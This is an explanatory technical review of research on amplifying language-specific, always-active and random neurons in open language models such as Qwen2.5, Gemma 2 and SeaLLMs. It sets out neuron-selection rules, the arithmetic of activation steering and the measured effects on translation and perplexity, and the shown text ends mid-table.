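# Amplifying language-specific, always-active and random neurons in language models: effects on output quality

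## What a neuron is, and how researchers choose which ones to amplify

Large language models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma contain hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, some of which are active mainly on text in one language. When researchers force these language-specific neurons to high values while the model runs, the model often switches to that language and still writes readable text. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* to neurons that are active on every sentence of a language, whatever else they respond to, and translation quality dropped sharply.

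Both groups consist of the same kind of unit, and Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified them in the same way. The difference must therefore come from which neurons they chose, how many, and what those neurons do without intervention. To understand the selection rules, we first need to know what a single neuron contributes.

### What one neuron adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes each layer as having an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on one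 token at a time. Both take input from the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The neurons at issue sit in the feed-forward part. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, write the plain version of such a layer as a sum:

FFN(x) = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + Aₘvₘ, where Aᵢ = act(x · kᵢ)

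Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors that training has fixed, so they are the same on every input. The product x · kᵢ is a single number, large when x points the same way as kᵢ. A simple function, written "act", turns that number into the activation Aᵢ. Each neuron is one term of the sum. It scales its output vector vᵢ by Aᵢ, and the layer adds the result to the stream. If Aᵢ goes from 0.5 to 3, the layer adds six times as much of vᵢ.

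Llama, Qwen and Gemma use a gated version, which Noam Shazeer tried out in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Each neuron now multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input:

FFN(x) = a₁u₁v₁ + a₂u₂v₂ + … + aₘuₘvₘ, where aᵢ = act(x · gᵢ) and uᵢ = x · wᵢ

The factor aᵢ is the gate. The factor uᵢ has no curve applied to it and can be positive or negative. Llama, Qwen and Google's PaLM adopted the SwiGLU variant, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Its curve is SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Gemma's gate uses a similar curve, GELU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). Both curves approach z when z is large and positive, and dip only slightly below zero when z is negative, to a minimum of about −0.28 for SiLU and about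 −0.17 for GELU. Zero is therefore a natural line between "on" and "off", though a neuron that is off usually has a small negative activation rather than exactly zero.

A neuron's activation can be defined as either the gate aᵢ or the product of the gate and uᵢ. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, use the gate and count a neuron as active when aᵢ is above zero. Most later work follows them, but the product is what reaches the residual stream. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, pooled over neurons and seven languages, the gate is above zero about a quarter of the time and the product about half the time. Because the gate is multiplied by uᵢ, raising it can push the residual stream along vᵢ or against it, depending on the sign of uᵢ at that token.

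Studies also differ in what they count as a neuron. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all of them feed-forward. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,359,872 in the same model, which matches the total number of outputs from every weight matrix in its layers, including attention. A set of 1,000 neurons in one study may therefore contain different kinds of components from a set of 1,000 in another, and make up a somewhat different share of the model.

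### Pushing neurons up and down

Amplification means raising a neuron's activation, or replacing it with a high value, while the model runs. The model's weights don't change. Studies differ in how they do this. Tang and colleagues raise each neuron to its average activation on text in the target language. Kojima and colleagues replace the activation with the median. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) add the average to the neuron's current activation, reasoning that addition preserves more information about the current context than replacement does.

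Rahmanisa and colleagues compare four ways to amplify neurons. Two use values stored in advance. The researchers run the model on sample sentences in, say, French, and average each neuron's activation over the tokens of each sentence. They then keep either the largest of these averages ("patched max") or the median ("patched median"), and hold the neuron at that value when the model works on new text. The other two methods take the highest activation the neuron reaches within the current sentence and either replace the neuron's activation with it or add it to that activation. These methods therefore amplify a Tamil neuron only slightly if its activation stays low throughout an English sentence.

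To deactivate a neuron, Gurgurov and colleagues set its activation to zero or a small negative number, while Rahmanisa and colleagues set it to zero or the neuron's 10th percentile. In a gated layer, most gate values are slightly negative, so setting an idle neuron to zero raises its activation slightly. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead replaces the activation with the neuron's average over all the *other* languages, which keeps it within its normal range.

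Changing neurons specific to the language the model is processing is called self-intervention, while changing those of another language, such as Russian neurons when the model is working on French, is called cross-intervention. For translation out of English, Rahmanisa and colleagues classify interventions by the output language, so amplifying French neurons during English-to-French translation counts as self-intervention.

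All of these operations require access to the model's internals, so the experiments use models with downloadable weights, most with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters.

### Measuring the effect

Four measures recur, and they catch different kinds of damage.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. It is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Some papers report the average itself, called the negative log-likelihood, and a rise of 1 in it multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Tang and colleagues measure perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia per language, all written after September 2022 so that the models could not have seen them in training. Perplexity takes little compute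 and is sensitive, but it measures only how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so a model can predict decent French fairly well and still write poor French.

BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by counting the runs of one to four words it shares with a human reference translation. Gibberish and a fluent translation into the wrong language both score near zero, so a collapse in BLEU could mean either. The score also depends on how the text is split into words. For translation into Japanese, which has no spaces between words, the six models tested by Rahmanisa and colleagues score below 0.5 without any intervention, even when the prompt names Japanese as the target. These scores are probably due more to how BLEU splits words than to the models, and they have almost no room to fall.

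Researchers can partly evaluate the output with a small classifier, usually fastText, that guesses its language. Kojima and colleagues let each model write 100 texts from an empty prompt and count a text as French if the classifier's score for French is above 0.5. This shows whether the language changed but not whether the text makes sense, so a list of French place names would also count as French.

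Researchers use a judge model to assess whether the output makes sense. Tang and colleagues ask the altered model translated everyday questions and have GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. Le and Li (2026) do the same with GPT-4o in *CRANE*. Judge scores come closest to what a reader means by quality, but they depend on the judge, which may score an answer lower for being in the wrong language as well as for being bad.

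### LAPE: selecting by how unevenly a neuron is active

The most common selection rule is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, from Tang and colleagues. It has five steps.

1. Run the model on a large sample of text in each language. For every neuron and every language, record the activation probability, which is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero.
2. For each neuron, divide its probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The result shows how the neuron's activity spreads over the languages.
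3. Compute the entropy of that spread: multiply each share by its logarithm, add up, and change the sign. Activity that falls on one language gives a score near zero. Activity that falls evenly on all of them gives the highest possible score.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.
5. Drop any neuron that is seldom active. To count as specific to French, its activation probability on French must exceed the 95th percentile of all the activation probabilities in the model.

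Suppose the sample has four languages, French, English, Thai and Tamil, and the activity threshold is 0.5. A hypothetical neuron has probabilities of 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 for these languages, which total 0.66. Its shares are therefore 0.909 for French and 0.030 for each of the others. The French share contributes 0.909 × 0.095 = 0.087 to the entropy, and the other three contribute 0.106 each. The score is about 0.40 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

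| Activation probability on French, English, Thai, Tamil | LAPE score (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 | French neuron |
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.84 | French and English neuron, if the 1% cut reaches that far |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 1.39 | out: active everywhere |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.39 | out: active nowhere in particular |
| 0.03, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | out: lowest possible entropy, but hardly ever active |

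The last row shows why the rule needs an activity threshold. Entropy depends only on proportions, so a neuron that is active on 3% of French tokens and never in other languages gets a perfect score. The threshold removes such neurons. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it is 0.515, so every neuron the rule selects is active on more than half the tokens of at least one language. A French LAPE neuron in that model is therefore active on most French tokens.

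Tang and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 million tokens in each of seven languages. It selects about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model. The counts for each language add up to about 34,500 because some neurons pass the activity threshold in more than one language. English has only 836 neurons, while the other six languages have between about 5,000 and 6,200 each. Tang and colleagues suspect that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer dedicated neurons. A simpler possible explanation is that neurons useful for English are also active on other languages, so the entropy rule discards them even if they matter a lot to English.

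Whether a neuron counts as language-specific depends on which languages are in the sample. A neuron equally active on French, Italian and Portuguese looks like a French neuron if French is the only Romance language in the sample. Adding the other two raises its LAPE score to 1.1 or more. The 18 languages of Rahmanisa and colleagues include all three, along with close pairs such as Indonesian and Malay, so their LAPE sets differ from those that seven languages would have given.

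Their sample is also far smaller, with about 30,000 words per language from the translation benchmark FLORES-200. The amount of text seems to matter. When they repeated the selection on XWinograd, a reasoning test with much less text, amplifying the resulting neurons did not improve performance on that test, and they attributed this to the shortage of tokens.

Later studies have kept this method, with small changes. Gurgurov and colleagues apply it to 21 languages and to newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B. They remove rarely active neurons before applying the entropy cutoff, which they vary from 1% to 5%. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same formula to define language-associated neurons.

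### The always-active rule

For comparison with LAPE neurons, Rahmanisa and colleagues use a second, much simpler rule. It selects every neuron whose activation is above zero on all sample sentences in one language. The rule ignores the neuron's activity in other languages, so the same neuron can be selected for French, Thai and all the rest. Rahmanisa and colleagues call these "baseline neurons", but "always-active" is the safer name because "baseline" suggests a random or neutral control, and these neurons are neither.

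The rule adapts one that Wang and colleagues used for a different purpose. They call a neuron "all-shared" if it is active on the same test item in all ten languages they compare. They check only the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The adapted rule requires a neuron to be active on all items in one language, rather than on one item in all languages.

The swap makes a difference. On one task, Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept the same type across all test items, while Rahmanisa and colleagues find thousands that are positive on every sentence. One likely reason is how Rahmanisa and colleagues measure a neuron's activation on a sentence. Their rule uses a single number per sentence, and when they describe such a number for the patched values, it is an average over tokens. If the rule also uses that average, a neuron can qualify even if it is off for most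 of the sentence. The gate barely goes below zero but can go far above it, so a few strongly positive tokens will keep the average positive.

The sets are usually large, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. For French in SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, the rule selects 17,814 neurons, about twenty times as many as the 897 that LAPE selects. (The paper labels both lists "proportions", but the figures are clearly counts.) In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it selects only 29 neurons for French, fewer than LAPE's 42, while in the 2-billion-parameter version it selects 6,592. Adding sentences to the sample can remove neurons from the set but never add them.

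### Ranking by average precision

Kojima and colleagues measure how well each neuron's output alone can identify a language. They collect 500 texts in each of six languages and average each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. To find French neurons, they mark the 500 French texts as positive and the 2,500 others as negative, then sort all 3,000 by the neuron's output. If all the French texts rank above the others, the neuron separates French perfectly.

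The researchers score each neuron by its average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as one moves down the sorted list. A perfect French detector scores 1. A neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17, because one text in six is French, and a neuron that ranks every French text last scores about 0.09. The researchers keep the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons, because a neuron whose output reliably drops on French is just as informative about French as one whose output rises.

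This method differs from LAPE in two ways. It ranks neurons by comparing activation values, regardless of whether they are above zero, so it can pick a neuron that is positive in every language as long as it is higher in French. Its intervention is also only partly amplification. Holding the top 1,000 neurons at their French median raises their activations on non-French text, but holding the bottom 1,000 at their French median lowers them.

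### Random draws

Researchers use randomly chosen neurons as a control to test whether changing any thousand neurons would have the same effect. In one condition, Tang and colleagues pick neurons at random for each language. Le and Li draw as many random neurons as their own method selects, from the same kinds of weight matrix.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses the strictest random control. The researchers choose random neurons from outside the selected pool, match the number of selected neurons in each layer, and shift each one by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart. This rules out the explanations that more harm comes from changing more neurons or from shifting the selected ones further. They match layers because the same shift can have different consequences early and late in the network.

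These controls all come from experiments that switch neurons off or move their activations away from their target-language values. For amplification, Rahmanisa and colleagues compare LAPE neurons with always-active ones but not with random ones.

### Selecting by effect, or by the whole distribution

LAPE's weakness is that it measures when a neuron is active, but not whether that activity has any effect. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) objects that the entropy score shows where language-selective units are and whether their activity correlates with a language, but not whether they make words of that language more likely.

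Le and Li try to select neurons by their contribution to the model's output. They propagate the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using a rule that keeps the total constant. This gives each neuron a share of the score, called its relevance, for every text. For each language, they then compute the kurtosis of the neuron's relevance values, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with high kurtosis on Vietnamese and low kurtosis on English and Chinese becomes a candidate Vietnamese neuron.

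Kurtosis is a debatable choice because it does not depend on scale, so a neuron whose relevance is tiny throughout can still have a high kurtosis. Le and Li use it to nominate candidates. They then test whether a set of candidates matters to a language by setting those neurons to zero and checking whether performance in that language drops more than in the others.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* objects instead that LAPE records only whether each activation is above zero. Its method draws a histogram of a neuron's activations for each language and measures how much area each pair of histograms shares, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If even the two most similar histograms from opposite groups overlap very little, the neuron counts as specific to the smaller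 group, which may be one language or several.

The distribution method finds neurons that LAPE misses. For example, a gate might have values around 0.5 in six languages and around 3 in French. Because it is positive in every language, its activation probabilities are all near 1 and their entropy is close to the maximum, but its larger activation distinguishes French. The reverse case is common for English, where between 63% and 72% of the neurons that the method finds have a negative average activation on English text. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the distribution method selects 2,972 for single languages, with 989 in common. About four in five LAPE neurons therefore fail the other test, so results for "language-specific neurons" depend on the rule used to select them.

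### How the always-active set relates to the others

The LAPE rule and the always-active rule select nearly opposite kinds of neuron. The earlier example neuron, with an activation probability of 0.90 in all four languages, is the kind that will be positive on every French, English, Thai and Tamil sentence, so it enters all four always-active sets. LAPE gives it the worst possible score because its activation probability doesn't differ between languages. The always-active rule requires only constancy within one language, so it also admits neurons that are constant across all of them. Accordingly, Rahmanisa and colleagues find much more overlap between the sets of different languages under the always-active rule than under LAPE.

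The LAPE and always-active sets can overlap. A French LAPE neuron that is positive on every French sentence belongs to both, and there may be many of these, given how often LAPE neurons are active in their own language. But even if all 897 French LAPE neurons in SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B were always active on French, they would make up only about 5% of the 17,814 always-active neurons. Amplifying the always-active set could then mean amplifying the French neurons along with about 17,000 others, most of which also respond to many other inputs.

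Gates are above zero only about a quarter of the time overall, so a randomly chosen neuron is likely to be off on most tokens. Always-active neurons are at the opposite end of the range and can't be treated as a random sample. The effects of disturbing one group are therefore weak evidence about the effects of disturbing the other.

An always-active neuron can be only weakly active, because the rule checks only whether its activation is positive. A neuron at 0.05 on every sentence qualifies, while one at −0.1 on a single sentence and 4 on all the others does not. How much a neuron adds to the stream also depends on the length of its output vector. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a contribution score by multiplying activation size by vector length and taking the result as a share of the layer's total. In BLOOMZ-7B, they find that all-shared neurons dominate the top 5% by this score.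 Neurons of a related kind thus tend to contribute heavily in that model at the last token, but the always-active rule does not guarantee a large contribution. Weak activation also limits the effect of "patched max", which holds each neuron at its own highest sentence average, so an always-active neuron that never gets above 0.05 will hardly change.

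## What the arithmetic of amplification predicts

Amplification changes one factor in a sum, so we can work out its immediate effect on paper before looking at any translation scores.

For each neuron, a gated layer adds aᵢuᵢvᵢ to the residual stream: the gate, times the other input-dependent factor, times the neuron's output vector. Suppose we hold the gates of a set of neurons at chosen values cᵢ. Each neuron in the set now adds cᵢuᵢvᵢ, while the rest of the layer adds what it did before. The layer's output therefore changes by

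push = (c₁ − a₁)u₁v₁ + (c₂ − a₂)u₂v₂ + …, summed over the neurons in the set

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the same difference for a single neuron in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, with one number in place of the product aᵢuᵢ. Rahmanisa and colleagues define a neuron as the output of the activation function. In their models that output is the gate aᵢ, so they most likely overwrite aᵢ and let uᵢ vary with the token. If they overwrote the product instead, each neuron would add the same vector at every token.

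The formula also covers newer open models such as Kimi K2, which uses SwiGLU layers according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). But it is exact only for one layer with a given input. When the set spans many layers, amplifying neurons in early layers changes the input to later ones, which also changes the activations of neurons outside the set.

### What a neuron does with its gate held open

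A gated neuron's output is normally a piecewise quadratic function of its input, as *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) points out. Holding the gate at cᵢ makes the output cᵢ(x · wᵢ)vᵢ, which is linear in x. The neuron still responds to the direction wᵢ, but the input no longer controls when the gate lets that response through.

That condition often affects the neuron's output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models, including Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. In most neurons the gate vector gᵢ and the input vector wᵢ are nearly perpendicular, and in several case studies both vectors detect the same concept in different ways. In a two-dimensional version with these vectors along the axes, the neuron adds a large positive multiple of its output vector only when both coordinates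 of the input are positive, on a quarter of the plane. With the gate held open, it does so on half the plane and subtracts the vector on the other half, including regions where its output had been close to zero.

The effect also depends on the direction of the output vector vᵢ relative to wᵢ. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and the stream's component along wᵢ is 2, ignoring normalisation for now. If vᵢ points the same way as wᵢ, a gate of 0.5 raises the component to 3 and a gate of 3 raises it to 8. If vᵢ points the opposite way, a gate of 0.5 lowers the component to 1, but a gate of 3 takes it to −4, so amplifying a neuron that normally reduces the component can reverse the component's sign.

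Always-active neurons may be especially prone to this. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have input and output vectors in nearly opposite directions. This held in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M, none of which has gated layers. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the gated model OLMo-7B, in which the more often a neuron's gate is open, the more its output vector tends to oppose wᵢ. If Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLMs follow the same pattern, an always-active set contains an unusually large share of neurons that weaken signals. Amplifying that set could then do harm for reasons that have little to do with language, though this remains a conjecture for these models.

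One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points towards the word "again", but holding its gate high would push against that word on about 85% of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens and found the gate positive and the other factor negative in 67.7% of cases, and both negative in another 17.3%. When both factors are negative, their product is positive and normally raises the probability of "again", most strongly where the word fits, such as after "once". Forcing the gate positive would lower the probability in those places.

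### How the push grows with the size of the set

If a set has n neurons, each contributing a push of length 1, and the average cosine between pairs of pushes is r, their sum has length √(n + n(n − 1)r). This length is √n when the directions are unrelated (r = 0) and n when they are identical (r = 1).

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the always-active set for French is 28 times as large as the LAPE set. The table shows how this ratio affects the push, using round set sizes and assuming that amplification changes each neuron's activation by the same amount.

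| Average cosine between individual pushes | Push from 200 neurons | Push from 5,600 neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 75 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 192 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 565 | 23 |
| 1 | 200 | 5,600 | 28 |

A very slight common direction among the neurons is enough to bring the ratio close to its maximum. An average cosine of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in any one pair, but its effect adds up over the more than 15 million pairs that 5,600 neurons form.

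Pushes can also cancel. Gurnee and colleagues describe two GPT-2 neurons whose output vectors have a cosine of −0.886. If these vectors were equally long and we moved both neurons equally, their combined push would be less than half as long as either alone. In gated layers, the varying sign of uᵢ can also cause cancellation, because two neurons with identical output vectors push in opposite directions when their uᵢ differ in sign. The number of amplified neurons is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their combined push.

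### How far each neuron moves

The assumption of equal movement is doubtful, because how far a gate moves depends on the gap between its forced and natural values. Suppose a French LAPE neuron has an average gate of 1.5 on French text and −0.1 on English text, and its highest average on any French sentence is 2.2. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from how LAPE selects neurons. Holding the gate at its French median, also about 1.5, removes its variation on French text but otherwise changes little there. On English text, it raises the gate by 1.6 on average. The "patched max" method, which holds the gate at the highest sentence average, raises it by an average of 0.7 on French text and 2.3 on English text.

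An always-active neuron might have an average gate of 1.0 on French and 0.9 on English, with a highest French sentence average of 1.4. Patched max moves it by only 0.4 on French and 0.5 on English. If all neurons in the two sets behaved like these two, the always-active push would be about 3 to 16 times as long as the LAPE push on French tokens and 1.2 to 6 times as long on English ones, rather than 5 to 28 times.

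For LAPE neurons, cross-intervention should disturb the model much more than self-intervention, because the neurons start further from their target values. The gap should be smaller for always-active neurons, since many of them have similar values in every language. The distinction between self- and cross-intervention is less clear in translation. When a model translates English into French with French neurons held high throughout, the intervention changes their values a lot on the English prompt but only a little on the French output. Rahmanisa and colleagues count the whole run as self-intervention.

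Patched max also sets all the neurons at once to their highest sentence averages on French text, which may come from different sentences. Each neuron did reach its own value on some French sentence, but the combination of several hundred or several thousand such values probably never occurs without the intervention, and the mismatch grows as more neurons are patched.

### What a fixed value erases

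Fixing a neuron's gate at one value also removes information. Suppose the gate is 0.2, 0.3, 4.0 and 0.1 on four successive tokens, which averages 1.15. Holding it at 1.15 leaves the average unchanged, but the gate no longer distinguishes the third token from the others.

We can separate the two effects by writing the natural gate as its average āᵢ plus a deviation dᵢ that varies from token to token. Each neuron's part of the push becomes

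(cᵢ − āᵢ)uᵢvᵢ − dᵢuᵢvᵢ

The term with cᵢ − āᵢ is the shift that researchers want. The term with dᵢ is the unwanted effect of holding the gate constant, which removes its deviations. Adding a constant to the gate preserves the deviations and so avoids this effect.

The damage from self-intervention should depend on the neuron and the text. A French LAPE neuron is mostly inactive on English text, so there is little variation to remove. On French text its value may vary a good deal, and self-intervention removes that variation. An always-active neuron can vary on text in any language, because the selection rule requires only that its value be positive. If later layers use that variation, fixing the neuron's value harms output in every language. If its gate barely changes, there is almost no harm.

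The evidence on whether it is better to replace activations or add to them is mixed. Gurgurov and colleagues found that adding to activations or multiplying them steers models better than replacing them. Rahmanisa and colleagues, using the highest activation in the current sentence, found that replacement and addition performed almost the same. They scored 0.74 and 0.73 on the Language Steering Shift (LSS), the share of test items on which an intervention raises the probability of the target-language answer relative to the source-language answer. But LSS compares the probabilities of two given answers, so an intervention could score well even if it erased much of what the model needs to write a paragraph.

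### What normalisation does to everything else

Amplifying neurons also weakens unrelated signals in the residual stream. A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it and again before the model computes its output probabilities. Llama's version divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies fixed weights, so if one part of the stream grows, every other part shrinks in proportion.

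Suppose the stream has length 100 and the push is perpendicular to it. A push of length 20 gives a total length of √(100² + 20²) = 102, so after rescaling the original content has 98% of its former strength. A push of length 300 gives a total of 316, which leaves the original content at 32%. Small pushes therefore barely weaken the original content, but the loss rises steeply once the push is about as long as the stream.

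Set size and whether the individual pushes align could together determine whether amplification is harmless or ruinous. If a LAPE set produces the push of 20, a set 28 times larger leaves the original content at 69% when the individual pushes are unrelated and at 18% when they are aligned, again assuming equal movement per neuron.

The loss of strength shrinks the differences between the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and these differences determine the odds between tokens. A difference of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1. At 98% strength, the odds are still about 135 to 1. At 32%, they fall to about 5 to 1, and with tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, a sampled text would soon contain wrong ones. This calculation assumes that the push changes every token's score equally. Real pushes usually change some scores more than others, and pushes in early layers also distort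 what later layers compute.

Gemma 2 needs a different calculation because it also normalises a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This limits how much a single layer can change the stream, however many neurons we amplify. Amplification instead shrinks the contribution of the other neurons in the same layer.

### Neurons with general jobs

Size alone may not determine the effect of amplification, because some neurons perform functions that matter in any language. The best-studied group regulates the model's confidence through the normalisation step.

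Gurnee and colleagues found one such "entropy neuron" in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2, with a long output vector but almost no direct effect on the token scores. They held it at increasingly high values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The divisor in the final normalisation rose dramatically and the model's predictions became much less certain, while the rank of the correct token mostly stayed the same. This experiment tests amplification with a random control, but it amplifies single neurons rather than large sets.

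Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by holding neurons at their average value, first with the final normalisation free to respond and then with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Entropy neurons add length in directions that have almost no effect on the model's output step, so the normalisation shrinks everything else, as in the calculation above. The team found these neurons in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

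Entropy neurons limit a model's confidence in its predictions. When GPT-2 Small saw a passage repeated word for word, stopping one of these neurons from rising above its earlier average cut the uncertainty of the predictions by up to 70%. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, extended this work to models including Llama-3-8B by giving them false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and asking for the fact again. Replacing the activations of entropy neurons with their averages made the models slightly more likely to copy the false answer. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge switched to the copied answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of the same number of neurons. If amplifying entropy neurons has the opposite effect, it could discourage copying, which translation needs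 for names and numbers.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Within its normal range, the neuron corrects the model's tendency to predict common tokens too often. Holding its activation far above that range should fill the text with rare tokens.

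Rahmanisa and colleagues don't sort always-active neurons by function, so it is unknown whether the sets contain many neurons of these kinds. If the model always picks its top-ranked token, entropy neurons alone could do little damage to a translation, because they mostly leave the ranking intact. Serious damage would then have to come from neurons that change the ranking, directly or by disturbing later layers.

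"Universal" neurons are nearly the opposite of always-active ones. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if separately trained copies of a model contain neurons that respond to the same inputs. About 1% to 4% of neurons qualified in the models they tested. These neurons are usually off, with occasional strong peaks, and are active less often than others in their layer. Some respond to non-English text, so a neuron can be common to many models and still be quite specific in what it responds to. Most of the very frequently active neurons were not universal.

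*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports that zeroing the 5% to 6% of neurons that are universal in GPT-2 Small shifts its predictions substantially, whereas zeroing all the others changes them little. That would make about 94% of the neurons nearly dispensable, which is surprising enough to need replication. The result also concerns deactivation, so it is weak evidence about amplifying always-active neurons.

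### Telling specificity from size

There are two possible explanations for why amplifying always-active neurons might do more harm than amplifying LAPE neurons. The first is that it matters which neurons we disturb, because some carry information or do jobs that all text depends on. The second is that the harm depends mostly on the length of the push, whichever neurons we amplify. Both could be partly true. The two explanations differ on what makes the output less readable, but not on what determines its language, because even if length explains all the damage, a push still has to point towards French to produce French.

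| Experiment | If specificity matters | If size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the LAPE and always-active pushes to the same length in each layer | Always-active neurons still do more damage | Damage is about equal |
| Raise the LAPE values until their push is as long as the always-active one | Text remains more readable than with always-active neurons | Text breaks down just as badly |
| Amplify random neurons, matching the LAPE set's layers and push length | Text suffers more or less than with LAPE neurons, depending on the jobs of the neurons drawn | Text stays as readable as with LAPE neurons |

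Cutting the always-active set down to the size of the LAPE set would be less informative, because both explanations predict that this would reduce the damage. Amplifying fewer neurons makes a smaller overall change to the activations and also disturbs fewer important neurons.

Two further experiments would test these mechanisms. The first would freeze the normalisation divisors during amplification, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons. If the harm comes from shrinking the rest of the residual stream, this should restore much of the text's quality. The second would compare setting the neurons' activations to a fixed value with adding a constant to them, keeping the average change the same. This would show how much of the harm comes from erasing the variation in those activations.

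Gemma 2 9B allows an easier test of whether the size of the neuron set explains the damage, because its always-active set for French is smaller than its LAPE set. If size is the explanation, amplifying the always-active neurons in this model should do little harm. Rahmanisa and colleagues report translation scores for always-active neurons only in their three smaller models, so their results don't test this prediction.

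## Direct comparison: amplifying language-specific and always-active neurons

Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified LAPE neurons and always-active neurons using the same models, methods and test data. Their 18 languages range from English, Chinese and French to Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili. They tested a small and a large model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), trained mainly on Chinese and English text; Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), mainly on English; and SeaLLMs-v3 (1.5 and 7 billion), mainly on Southeast Asian languages. They selected neurons on the development part of FLORES-200 and measured perplexity and translation on its separate test part.

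The researchers first used LSS to find which way of setting the neurons' values moves a model most reliably towards a chosen language. They then applied that method and measured accuracy, perplexity and translation quality.

### Choosing how to set the values

The LSS test uses unfinished factual sentences, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", each with a correct answer in 15 languages. A question counts as a success if the intervention raises the target-language answer relative to the source-language one, however slightly. The researchers dropped questions whose answer is the same word in two languages, such as "Jerman", which means Germany in both Indonesian and Malay. Scores differ by multiples of 0.54 percentage points, which implies 185 questions per language pair.

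They ran this test on the three small models, with four ways to amplify neurons and two ways to deactivate them.

| Setting | What happens to each LAPE neuron of the target language | Mean LSS |
|---|---|---|
| pmax | held at its highest sentence average in that language | 0.92 |
| pmedian | held at its median sentence average in that language | 0.91 |
| =max | replaced by its highest activation in the current sentence | 0.74 |
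| +max | raised by its highest activation in the current sentence | 0.73 |
| =0 | set to zero | 0.41 |
| =10p | set to its 10th percentile | 0.16 |

The two patched settings beat the two that depend on the current sentence by a statistically significant margin, and hardly differ from each other. All six means are probably a little too low. For Indonesian sentences, the reported average over 14 target languages is the sum of their scores divided by 15 rather than 14. If the overall means contain the same error, the corrected means are about 0.99 for pmax and 0.18 for =10p.

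The Tamil results show why the stored values work better. English input barely activates Qwen2.5-0.5B's Tamil neurons, so =max shifts none of the questions towards Tamil, whereas pmax shifts 99% of them.

Setting neurons to zero is an unreliable way to deactivate them. In Gemma 2 2B, setting the English neurons to zero made English answers relatively more likely on every Indonesian question, whereas setting them to their 10th percentile did so on only 10% of the questions. Setting idle neurons to zero may have weakly amplified them.

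Always-active neurons also shift the answers, though less reliably. Averaging the pmax scores for Indonesian sentences over the 14 target languages gives the following.

| Model | LAPE neurons | Always-active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96% | 87% |
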